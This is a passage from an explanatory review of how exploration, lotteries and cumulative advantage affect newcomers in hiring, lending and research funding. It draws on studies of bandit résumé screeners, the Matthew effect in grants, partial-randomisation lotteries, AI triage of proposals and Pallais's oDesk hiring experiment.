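Even that disadvantage is uncertain. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two algorithms' hiring rates over the period, and the estimates were nearly identical by the end. Among the people the firm interviewed, the bonus algorithm did slightly better. Of the interviewees whom only one algorithm ranked in its top quarter, the firm hired 14.2 percent of the bonus algorithm's picks and 9.9 percent of the supervised model's.

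The estimated rates are probably too high for both algorithms. At 32 percent, 2,275 interviews would produce about 730 hires, but the firm received around 200 applications per opening, which implies only about 200 openings. Whether an applicant gets a job depends partly on who else is competing, but the method treats each person's chance as fixed. The estimates are better evidence that both algorithms beat the recruiters than of the size of the improvement.

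The quota did much worse than the bonus because it had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, regardless of who had applied. The bonus algorithm picked several from some batches and none from others. This is evidence against a rigid quota over small batches. A yearly quota would leave more room to wait for strong candidates, but the paper's main comparison does not include one.

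### Whether the algorithm learned anything

The benefit of exploration is supposed to come from learning, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. An algorithm could add an outcome to its data only if the recruiters had interviewed the person it chose. If its choices had been unrelated to the recruiters' choices, they would have had only about 130 people in common.

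This restriction probably also makes the bonus last longer than it would in a live system. In the researchers' example, the algorithm selects 50 theatre majors for interviews, but recruiters interviewed only five. It therefore learns from five outcomes instead of 50, which by the LinUCB formula leaves the bonus for theatre majors about three times as large as it would otherwise be. The Black and Hispanic share of the algorithm's picks did not fall over the period. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants were doing well enough in interviews to keep being selected, but slow learning could produce the same pattern.

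To show the algorithms learning, the researchers had to run a simulation that kept the real applicants but used invented outcomes. In it, Black applicants' chance of success rose steadily through 2018 until every one of them would be hired. The algorithm with the bonus first chose more Black applicants because its estimates for them were uncertain, then raised those estimates as the successes came in. The supervised model raised its estimates much later because it rarely chose Black applicants and so had little data on their successes.

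When White or Asian applicants improved, the supervised model learned this quickly because it was already choosing many of them. The bonus algorithm also learned it quickly, but did not choose only that group while its estimates for Black and Hispanic applicants were still uncertain. When Black or Hispanic applicants got worse, the bonus algorithm chose fewer of them but kept choosing a few to check its estimates.

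The simulation demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but under an extreme change that no real firm would see. It also shows that a greedy allocator can recover, since the supervised model still chose some Black applicants and its errors were eventually corrected. In the real data, 4.2 percent of 2,275 interviews is about 95 people. A forward-looking firm might have wanted more trials, but the study cannot establish this because it did not observe the benefit those trials were supposed to bring.

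### What counts as a good applicant

In this study, an applicant counts as good if the firm would hire them. If the firm's interviewers undervalue people from some group, their rejections enter the data as evidence that the group is weak. Exploration can correct a shortage of interviews, but when the interviews are unfair, it would make the algorithm learn the interviewers' bias more quickly.

A hire also requires the applicant to accept the offer, so the researchers repeated the analysis using offers instead of hires. The pattern was similar. Fewer than 2 percent of interviewees were Black or Hispanic under the supervised model, compared with about 15 percent with the bonus.

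The researchers also looked at how people performed after joining, but they had ratings for only 180 employees and promotion records for 233. Employees favoured by the algorithm that imitated the recruiters were less likely to get a top rating. Higher scores from the bonus algorithm were associated with more promotions but not clearly with better ratings, and the pattern was reversed for the version trained on offers. Everyone in these records had already passed both the recruiters and the interviewers, so there is no performance data on the people whom only exploration would have let in.

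### Live tests

Li and colleagues say the ideal test would assign screening methods at random. As of December 2026, there seems to have been no live trial of a résumé screener with an exploration bonus, and no replication at another firm. Li and colleagues also found no reports of firms using bandit methods in the industry surveys they reviewed, but the surveys they cite date from 2018 and 2020.

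The closest thing to a new test is a laboratory-style experiment that Baumann and Kübler (2025) registered as *Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?*, to run from August 2025 to August 2026. It records how often managers follow the recommendations of different hiring algorithms, how many men and women they hire, and how much early good or bad experiences affect their later choices. Managers' responses matter because an algorithm's exploration has no effect if they overrule it whenever it recommends someone unfamiliar. Results do not seem to have appeared yet.

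*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of a different way to try more people. The researchers randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs to either a résumé screen or an interview with an AI system. Those who got through either route then had the same kind of human interview, which 54 percent of candidates from the AI route passed, compared with 34 percent from the résumé route. The AI route also tended to select younger applicants with fewer credentials. Five months later, 23 percent of applicants in the AI group had new jobs, compared with 18 percent in the résumé group.

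*Better Together* (2025), micro1's account of its own system, reports that the AI interview lasted up to 40 minutes and tested specific programming skills. Such interviews reduce the need for exploration. If testing an applicant costs almost nothing, a firm can test everyone instead of choosing which unfamiliar people get one of a few interviews. The interviews are not themselves exploration in the bandit sense, because nothing in the design favours applicants whose ability is more uncertain. The approach depends on the AI interview measuring the right skills, and the main check on that is again the human interviewers' verdict.

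Exploration by one employer matters less to an applicant if other employers would interview them anyway. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana, and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. It examines 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would predict. If employers follow these recommendations, those applicants never get an interview that could prove the algorithms wrong. The figure does not show how many of them would have done well, which employers could learn only by interviewing some of them.

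### Affirmative action as exploration by people

Employers have sometimes had to try people they would otherwise have passed over, which offers a rough test of what employers learn from trying them. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied a US rule that requires larger federal contractors to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Because firms gain and lose federal contracts, he could see what happened when the rule began to apply to a workplace and when it stopped.

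His data cover 1978 to 2004, and his main sample contains 36,030 workplaces. Before a workplace came under the rule, the Black share of its employees followed the same trend as at workplaces that never had a contract. In the five years after it came under the rule, the share rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from a typical level of about 14 percent. After the rule stopped applying, growth slowed from about 0.32 to 0.17 points a year, which still added roughly 0.8 points in five years.

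The expectation of winning another contract doesn't seem to explain why firms kept increasing the Black share of their workforce. That share was still rising at firms that had gone four years without a contract, although their chance of getting one in the next year was only about 8 percent. The increase after a contract ended was also about the same at firms that later won another contract as at firms that never did.

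Kurtulus (2016) used some of the same data and found a much smaller effect, which faded within a few years. Miller argues that comparing current contractors with everyone else hides most of the effect, because the comparison group includes former contractors whose hiring the rule had already changed.

The pattern fits employers learning something from trying more Black applicants and continuing to use it. Miller's explanation is "screening capital", meaning lasting investments in judging applicants, such as job tests, trained recruiters, links with schools and learning by experimentation. But his data contain no individual applicants or hires, and he cannot rule out other explanations. For example, new Black employees may have referred friends or made the workplace more attractive to other Black applicants. A change that spreads through referrals would last even if the employer revised no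 beliefs.

Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, found that court orders against American law enforcement agencies raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. Those gains did not erode in the 15 years after the orders ended, but they stopped growing, whereas the Black share of employees kept growing at the private employers Miller studied. Officers who stay for a whole career could explain a steady share. Continued growth is harder to explain without a lasting change in how employers find or judge applicants, so the private firms are better evidence of learning.

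## Near-equal applicants in research funding: cumulative advantage and lotteries

A research grant gives a scientist a trial, much as an interview gives one to a job applicant. It also pays for staff and time, and the winner can list it in the next application, so winning one grant may make it easier to win another. *Cumulative advantage*, also called the *Matthew effect*, is a process in which an early success raises the chance of later ones, so a small initial difference, or luck, can grow into a large gap. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton took the second name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For to all those who have, more will be given".

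An allocator starves newcomers by giving them too few trials, whereas cumulative advantage concerns how a trial affects a candidate's later chances. In the translator example, a job gave the marketplace information about the newcomer and changed nothing else. A grant can also improve the winner's work, and it can lead reviewers to judge the winner's next proposal more kindly. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* names these as the two main mechanisms. A grant decision can also affect who applies next time, if the losers give up. A funder that tries plenty of newcomers can therefore still produce cumulative advantage, and the greedy marketplace can starve a newcomer even though winning a job doesn't improve a translator's work.

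Unequal funding does not prove that either problem exists. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concedes that some concentration is reasonable because researchers differ in quality. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated academic careers with language-model agents that publish, review and apply for grants. Narrowly winning an early grant gave the agents no significant advantage over the next three years, but resources still became concentrated, and nearly half of the agents ran out of them.

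### Either side of a Dutch funding line

To measure the effect of winning a grant, researchers need winners and losers who were equally promising beforehand. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares such applicants for the Veni, a €250,000 grant for Dutch researchers who recently finished a doctorate. Every winner has a higher evaluation score than every loser, but applicants just above and just below the funding line have almost the same score. If their later careers differ sharply, while neighbours elsewhere in the ranking have similar careers, the award is the likely cause. This method is called a *regression discontinuity* design.

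| Later outcome | Two ranks just below the line | Two ranks just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Further funding after four years | – | €40,000 more |
| Further funding after eight years | – | €180,000 more |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. This comparison covers four large Dutch and European grants and excludes the Veni itself.

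Part of the gap arose because narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than narrow winners. Bol and colleagues checked whether the losers had left academia or moved abroad more often, but this did not explain the difference. Among those who applied, about 44 percent of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10 percent. Applying less often therefore explains roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or 8 if we use the winners' success rate.

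The winners' published work does not seem to explain the rest. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, but neither measure jumped at the funding line. Later reviewers may have given the winners credit for the earlier award, or the grant may have given them time to write better proposals, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

### A replication with six funders

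Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the test with 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Britain, Luxembourg and Austria. Of the applicants who won an early grant, 26 percent went on to win a later-career grant from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Most of that gap reflects earlier differences between the two groups. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, and the estimated probability that the true effect is zero or negative is about 9 percent.

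The effect near the funding line is much smaller than in the Dutch data, and it varies between funders. In Luxembourg, 46 percent of narrow winners and 14 percent of narrow losers won later funding. At Canada's main health research funder, 38 percent of narrow winners and 50 percent of narrow losers did, possibly because that funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked losers. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, an announcement from the Research on Research Institute, which ran the study, reports evidence of the effect across all funders. That claim is too strong for applicants near the funding line.

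To study applicants further from the funding line, the researchers built a statistical model that infers each applicant's quality from review scores and citations. In this model, applicants of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years if they had won, compared with 29 percent if they had lost. Earlier winners did not get better review scores, and may have got slightly worse ones. The advantage thus seems to come mostly from winners being more likely to apply again, and funders can influence that cheaply by telling applicants who narrowly lost how close they came.

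A reviewer for the journal eLife called the evidence that the effect generalizes very strong, but noted that the quality model leaves out factors such as funders moving into new fields. The study also could not follow applicants from one funder to another. An applicant who lost and then turned to a different funder looks the same in the data as one who gave up, so the study may overstate the effect.

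The replication also tested the opposite idea, that early rejection improves researchers' later work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) had found that narrow losers who stayed in science and applied again did more highly cited work than narrow winners. The replication found the same pattern. Between their two applications, returning losers near the funding line had an average citation score of 6.35, compared with 3.90 for returning winners, where 1 is the norm for the field.

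Narrow losers who apply again can outperform narrow winners who do so even if rejection changes nobody. Suppose that among 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, half go on to do work with a citation score of 6 and half do work with a score of 2. If 20 winners from each half apply again, their average score is 4. If 20 of the successful losers apply again but only five of the others do, the returning losers average 5.2. Traag and colleagues think this selection explains the pattern. When they counted everybody near the line, including those who never returned, the losers' later work was no better cited than the winners'. A reviewer added that the pattern seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian one. Rejected applicants therefore have little reason to expect the rejection itself to help them.

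### What reviewers can and cannot tell apart

In the Dutch competition, applicants a few ranks apart on the same side of the funding line did about equally well in later funding, but over the whole ranking, higher-ranked applicants had more impact. The committees could apparently tell strong applicants from weak ones but could not distinguish those ranked close together. These results provide little evidence about applicants far below the line, and no reason to think that a funder could pick at random from all applicants without funding worse research.

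Funders can study this more easily than lenders, because rejected scientists keep publishing, while a lender rarely sees what a rejected applicant would have done with a loan. But a funder still does not see how the rejected project would have turned out.

Low agreement among reviewers also limits how reliably proposals can be ranked. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analyzed 2,267 applications to two British research councils and found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers. Suppose that three reviewers score each proposal, and that each score is the sum of a quality they all recognize and an independent error. If two proposals differ by 0.2 standard deviations of that quality, the better one gets the higher average score only about 55 percent of the time. If they differ by two standard deviations, the figure is about 92 percent. These percentages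 may overstate reviewers' accuracy, since a prejudice they all share against unknown applicants would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

### Three reasons to draw lots

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers make the distinctions they can, and a random draw decides among the proposals they can't separate. With 100 applicants and 20 grants, a funder could support the ten highest-rated proposals, choose ten of the next 20 at random, and reject the other 70. Funders have three separate reasons to do this, which lead to different lottery designs.

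Fairness between equals is the main concern of Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a reason why fairness owes someone a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw ignores the other's claim. Broome argues that if equal claims require equal chances, a claim that is only slightly weaker cannot leave a person with no chance at all. Jain and colleagues turn this into a lottery in which the chance of person i is

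cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where cᵢ is the strength of that person's claim. Patients with survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49 would have a 51 and a 49 percent chance of getting the kidney. The fairness axiom of Singh and colleagues would give it to the first patient every time, because nobody doubts whose chance is higher. Broome's lottery therefore applies even when the allocator knows everything.

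For the same reason, it doesn't favour newcomers as such. If claims equal expected success rates, the new translator and the veteran would each beat the incumbent in 46 percent of draws, although the marketplace has much more to learn about the new translator. Posterior sampling also randomizes, but it treats the two differently.

Drawing lots among similar applicants also creates a randomized experiment, so a funder can compare winners with losers to measure what its money achieves. If the funder keeps the reviewers' scores, it can also check whether winners with higher scores did better research. The lottery counts as exploration only if the funder collects the results and uses them in later rounds, and the funder learns nothing from it about proposals that never entered the draw.

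A lottery also limits the harm from errors that several funders share. Suppose four funders consider the same 100 applicants and use the same AI system to rank them. Without a lottery, all four reject the person in 25th place. With the partial lottery and separate draws, that person has a 1 in 16 chance of losing all four times. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues with at least three decision-makers, accepting a 2 percent loss in expected utility reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 percent. This argument holds even if the applicants are not equal, as long as the ranking might be wrong.

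### The cost of randomizing

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient has a 99 percent chance of survival and another has a 1 percent chance, the second could still win the kidney. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they suggest a partial lottery that leaves out very strong and very weak claims.

They also find that randomizing near the cutoff makes selection only slightly less accurate. They used Swiss data on 78,294 unemployed people to model a hypothetical programme for those who would otherwise remain out of work for at least a year, with places for a quarter of them. When models picked the people at highest risk, about 63 percent of those chosen remained out of work that long. Drawing half of the places by lot from people near the cutoff lowered this figure by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because the models could barely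 distinguish between those people's risks. It would be larger if places were scarcer or the draw covered more people.

Another version randomizes according to how much the models' selections differ. The researchers trained 11 models on different random halves of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected, and filled the remaining places by lottery, with each person's chance proportional to the number of models that selected them. With one type of model, this randomized 32 percent of the places and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a similar amount of randomizing near the cutoff.

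Their third version focuses on people unlike those in the training data, who should include many newcomers. It takes the places that these people would have won anyway and allocates them by lottery among the whole group. This changes which of them win but gives the group no more places. In the Swiss data, the group made up a fifth of the population and got 1 to 3 percent of the places. A funder that wanted to learn about these people would have to set aside places for them.

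People who reject the idea of claims may think a lottery has no benefit that would justify even a small loss. Jain and colleagues reply that the apparent loss often lies within the model's margin of error, so there may be no real loss. They also argue that inconsistent human judges do not already provide enough randomness, because human errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. They would not use lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant deserves a verdict on the facts of their own case.

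A more serious objection for newcomers is that reviewers still decide who enters the lottery. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, agreed measure of success or partner organization. A rival who wants to study an English-language system has all of these. If reviewers keep favoring the proposal that is more ready, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A lottery among polished proposals would not help this researcher, who needs money to prepare one.

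### What the funders' lotteries have shown

The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run the best-documented lottery trial. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked applications for grants of up to £10,000 against a quality threshold, and the Academy has chosen winners at random from the roughly 60 percent that pass. According to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the latest round received over 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the trial. The share of applications from people of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. The Academy has extended the scheme to 2028.

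Most of that rise in awards came from the change in who applied. If Asian applicants' chances relative to everyone else's had stayed the same, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16 percent. The draw may have had a larger effect on non-white applicants as a whole. In interim figures from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), their share of applications rose from 25 to 35 percent and their share of awards from 19 to 34 percent. The increase in applications accounts for a little over half of the increase in awards.

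Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that did not use a lottery, and estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, most steeply among Asian and British Asian applicants. One of the three works for the Academy, but the comparison is sensible.

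In the cumulative-advantage studies, much of the damage came from people not applying. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that people who had previously ruled themselves out were now applying. Applicants who lost the draw could also tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and been unlucky, which may make them more willing to try again. The drawback is that more people spend time on applications that fail. If the number of grants had stayed the same, each applicant's chance would have fallen by about 45 percent.

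Nobody yet knows whether the lottery funds better or worse research than the old system. The Academy says three years was too short to tell, since its grants last up to two years. Its published results also do not show how many winners had never held a grant, so the evidence on newcomers is indirect.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the draw as an experiment and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. These results agree with the Dutch finding that winning does not visibly raise output, but the sample is too small to rule out that winning cuts publications by a third or raises them by almost 40 percent.

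The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, planned a more direct test for 2022 to 2024. In its design (NNF, 2022), the panel makes its usual yes-or-no decision on every proposal. It also sorts the proposals into those it would certainly fund, those it would certainly reject and a grey zone, which is settled by a draw. Comparing the two sets of choices would show what the lottery changes, but no results seem to have appeared. *Assessment lotteries*, a page from CoARA, an international coalition for reforming research assessment, says the effect of lotteries "remains largely unknown".

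Acceptance of lotteries is also mixed. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, studied a partial lottery for money to improve research culture. Participants worried that it was blunt, unfair, and might lower quality. Davies and Ingram recommend telling applicants how much chance already affects ordinary peer review.

### AI that screens proposals

Funders are also turning to AI to cope with the number of applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that people attribute the rise in competition partly to AI tools that make proposals easier to write and partly to tighter budgets. RoRI's *Funding by Algorithm* (2025) draws on the experience of 13 funders on three continents, at different stages of exploring or using AI.

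The clearest recent case involves CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that receives money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals in one call before anyone read them. Within two weeks, CRANE promised to reassess all of the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). By contrast, the European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to let AI summarize or assess a proposal, even on their own computers.

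Yusuf's study gives some idea of what such a tool might discard. Six open-weight models scored the British applications several times each. The best model's average scores correlated at 0.26 with human reviewers' average scores and at 0.17 with the final panel's. Yusuf suggests such scores could help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

The risk depends on how many proposals the tool rejects. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, rejecting the bottom half by AI score would remove about 35 percent of the proposals that reviewers place in their top fifth. Rejecting only the bottom tenth would remove 4 to 5 percent of them. Yusuf's models were small and well behind current ones, and CRANE's tool may have been better. But a model that agreed more closely with reviewers would also reproduce any prejudice they have against unknown applicants.

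As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published measurements of how AI screening affects first-time applicants. UKRI announced in September that it would compare AI assessments of past applications with its reviewers' decisions. It could report the results separately for applicants who had never held a grant, with almost no extra work. This would show whether AI judges newcomers more harshly than reviewers do, but not which judgments are right.

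A funder that screens with AI could learn more by sending a random sample of the AI's rejections to human reviewers and funding some of those that pass. The random loans at Monedo served the same purpose. CRANE may have unintentionally set up the first half of this experiment, the human review. If its new reviewers do not see the AI's decisions, the reassessment will show how many of the proposals the tool rejected would have won, and how many of those came from newcomers.

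## Who pays for trying newcomers, and who bears the risk

A public research funder loses nothing when a scientist it took a chance on later wins money from someone else, since its aim is good research. An employer that takes a chance on a newcomer pays for the trial, but a rival may then hire that person. An allocator can therefore try too few newcomers even if it estimates their abilities perfectly and takes every later round into account, because much of the later benefit goes to somebody else.

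### How talent goes undiscovered

*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models this problem in labour markets. It assumes that a novice's talent shows only on the job, and that the whole industry can then see it, much as every studio can learn something about a director from a film's takings. The talent is useful to any firm in the industry but has no use outside it. The model also assumes that workers cannot commit to stay at an agreed wage, so a firm that finds a star must match rivals' offers, and that workers cannot pay for their own trial because they lack the money to cover the cost of production.

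Relaxing some of these premises would solve the problem. If rivals could not see which novices were good, the firm could keep the good ones at a modest wage. A long contract signed before the trial would have the same effect. If novices could pay for the trial, the firm would not need to profit from them later.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an industry has a fixed number of jobs, and the revenue a novice brings in each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One year of work reveals the figure, and the worker can then stay for eight more years. Wages are measured as the amount above what the worker could earn elsewhere, and nobody discounts the future.

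A novice brings in 50 on average and accepts a wage of 0, so a firm will pay up to 10 for a veteran who brings in 60. The firm prefers any veteran who brings in more than 50 to a novice, but the industry as a whole would earn the most by replacing every veteran who brings in less than 75 with a novice.

| | Firms keep veterans above 50 | Firms keep veterans above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs held by novices | 20% | 33% |
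| Average revenue per job | 70 | 75 |
| Wage of a veteran who brings in 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Wage of a novice | 0 | −25 |

No firm has a reason to move to the higher cutoff alone. If it replaces a veteran of 60 with a novice who turns out to be a 90, its rivals bid the novice's wage up to 40, which leaves the firm with 50, the same as before.

The negative wage in the last row is what a novice pays for a trial. A novice who paid 25 would have a one in four chance of exceeding 75, and would then earn an average of 12.5 a year for eight years. The expected gain is 25, equal to the price, so the trial is worth buying for anyone who has the money. Established workers do better when novices cannot pay for trials. The star earns 40 instead of 15, and the veterans between 50 and 75, who are half of all veterans in this market, keep jobs they would otherwise lose. Terviö describes the same outcome, in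 which firms bid too much for incumbents and the industry fills up with mediocre ones.

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* tests for this pattern in four decades of performance records from one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced people firms hired were worse than the average recent novice, and around 40 percent fell short of a stricter hiring threshold. Terviö's argument can't explain the first figure, because in the example no firm would hire a veteran below 50. The study's explanation is that firms short of cash have strong incentives to hire a known, weak candidate over a novice with more potential.

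### 952 first jobs

To test whether employers hire too few newcomers, Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, gave some of them jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace much like the one in the translator example. Employers there had to rate each worker publicly from one to five when a job ended. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and compared them with the other 2,815.

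The workers copied census records into a spreadsheet, a task Pallais did not need done. She rated them on speed, accuracy, punctuality and whether they followed the instructions. Half of the workers could receive only a bland comment that it had been a pleasure to work with them. In the other half, anyone rated at least four also got a comment describing their speed, accuracy and punctuality. The table shows how people fared over the next two months, excluding Pallais's own jobs.

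| Earlier jobs on oDesk | What Pallais gave them | Found work | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 12% | $10 |
| None | job and bland comment | 30% | $27 |
| Some | nothing | 55% | $121 |
| Some | job and bland comment | 53% | $101 |
| Some | job and detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

One job nearly tripled the earnings of people without a record, even though 18 percent of those hired never returned the file or logged any hours. For people with a record, one more ordinary rating made no significant difference, just as one more success barely changes the estimate for the veteran translator. The detailed comments did help them, probably because ordinary ratings contained so little information. Before the experiment, 64 percent of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk had a perfect rating of five, so a long record can leave an employer almost as uncertain as no record.

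Pallais also checked whether the workers' later advantage came from skills they learned on the job or from other employers seeing that they had been hired. The average worker spent only 7.6 hours on the task and got no training. While they were working, other employers could see that they had been hired but could not yet see a rating. The workers found no more outside work than the control group that week, and began to find more when their ratings appeared.

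These workers could have gained at the expense of others like them. To check, Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that employment grew more in those where her workers mostly applied. She estimates an extra 950 hours of work a week across the marketplace, nearly as many as the extra hours worked by the people she had hired, so they took few jobs from others. Hourly pay fell by about 22 cents, which is a loss for established workers and fits Terviö's account. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because she did not assign the categories at random. Even on her more cautious assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700, although the spreadsheets were worthless.

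The workers Pallais studied were mostly Filipinos on a website in 2010. Pallais thinks ratings may matter more on the site than in ordinary low-wage jobs, because employers knew so little about applicants. But hiring someone offline costs more, so the shortage of first jobs could be larger there.

### Who keeps what a trial reveals

Employers on oDesk had little reason to hire and rate workers as Pallais did. She spent an average of $16.64 on each person she hired, or about $15,800 in all. She estimated that the extra employment raised workers' earnings by $52,000 over six months, but raised the combined profits of all employers by only $2,800. An employer that did the same would have got usable work for its money, but almost none of the benefit from the ratings.

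The marketplace was in a better position. A 10 percent commission on the extra earnings would have brought it $5,200 in those six months, and the workers' advantage was still growing when they ended. A video platform usually keeps more of the benefit, because viewers' reactions stay in its own logs and it earns money from every later view.

A platform can also use part of that gain to make newcomers worth trying. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, considers creators who decide how much effort to put into a video before anyone has seen their work. If a share μ of viewers will like the video, the creator expects to gain

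α·μ·(m + H·P(μ)) − c(μ),

where α is the creator's share of the revenue, m is the number of trial views, P(μ) is the chance of passing the trial, H is the number of further views for those who pass, and c(μ) is the cost of making a video that good.

Suppose that a creator receives half the value of each liked view (α = 0.5), a trial guarantees 300 views (m), and passing it brings another 10,000 (H). Extra editing would raise the chance that a viewer likes the work (μ) from 0.3 to 0.4 and the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected number of liked views then rises from 690 to 2,520, a gain of 1,830, but the creator receives only half of that gain, 915. If the editing costs as much as 1,200 liked views are worth, it is worthwhile overall, but the creator won't do it. A bounty for passing can cover the missing 285. Since editing raises the chance of winning the bounty by 0.4, the bounty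 must be worth about 715 liked views. Nguyen shows that such a payment works best when the pass mark is neither very easy nor nearly impossible, and that guaranteed views increase effort most when they come early. These results come from a model that assumes creators cannot fake viewers' reactions.

Employers keep part of the benefit of trying newcomers. When a worker leaves, the firm loses the benefit of what it learned about that person, as in Terviö's model. But it still has what it learned about a type of applicant, such as theatre majors, and rivals can copy that knowledge only by noticing whom the firm hires. An employer therefore keeps more of the benefit when its résumé screener explores types of applicants than when it takes a chance on one individual. Pallais makes the related point that private information about past hires makes novices more attractive to employers. This can hurt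 workers, because other employers may take it as a bad sign when the firm does not keep someone on.

Lenders face a similar calculation. The lender in the earlier example needed about 240 more applicants to justify ten trial loans to salaried people without credit files. If a rival noticed the results and took half of those applicants, the lender would need about 480, nearly five years' worth. If competition then pushed interest rates down until no lender profited from the group, no number of applicants would justify the trial loans.

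Someone other than the allocator can pay. Pallais suggests that governments could subsidize firms that hire young workers, hire such workers themselves and publish honest evaluations, or provide realistic work tests. On oDesk, an agency run by an established worker could vouch for beginners in return for part of their pay. Pallais reports that Stanton and Thomas (2012) found these beginners much more likely to get a first job, and that the advantage disappeared once employers could see the workers' own ratings. The agency shares in the value of finding good workers, so it has a reason to look for them.

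### One algorithm or many

When nobody wants to pay for trials, newcomers depend partly on firms making different mistakes, so that one firm tries a person whom another has rejected. Firms that all use the same algorithm may wrongly reject the same people.

Hedden and Raghavan study choosers who repeatedly pick between two options with unknown success rates. Every chooser starts with the same small sample of outcomes for each option and is greedy, always picking the option that looks better on the results seen so far. In the shared arrangement everyone sees all the results, while in the separate one choosers are divided into k groups and see only their own group's results. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, with enough rounds, an outsider who examines all the records at the end is more likely to pick the wrong option under the shared arrangement than under the separate one.

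The proof relies on a greedy learner eventually settling on one of two options. Let p be the probability, given the starting sample, that it settles on the worse one. In the long run, a shared learner then misleads the outsider with probability p. Separate groups do so only if all k settle on the worse option, which has probability pᵏ. If they settle on different options, the combined records contain many outcomes for both, so the outsider can easily tell which is better.

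In the earlier example, a greedy marketplace dropped an excellent new translator with probability 0.32. Three marketplaces with separate records would all drop that translator with probability 0.32³, or about 0.03, so the translator will almost certainly find steady work somewhere. The average client gains nothing, because each marketplace still has a 0.32 chance of losing the translator. Clients benefit only if somebody combines the records and acts on them.

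Marketplaces that learn separately also need a starting belief that gives the newcomer a chance. If they all begin with the Beta(2, 2) prior, each ranks the newcomer behind the incumbent from the start, and none ever offers a first job, however many marketplaces there are.

In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation, described earlier, firms with separate opinions also did better than firms with a shared one, but partly because they had more data. Each separate firm started with five outcomes of its own for every candidate, so ten of them had 50 per candidate, while ten firms with a shared opinion had only five. When a single shared algorithm received all the separate firms' early data, its regret was much lower than theirs, and the final records in the two cases identified the best candidates about equally well.

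Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a shared algorithm is less of a problem than its critics think. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, so sharing mostly changes who is left out rather than how many. They consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. They also doubt that firms could easily build a pooled algorithm, since it would mean collecting the opinions of every hiring manager it replaced.

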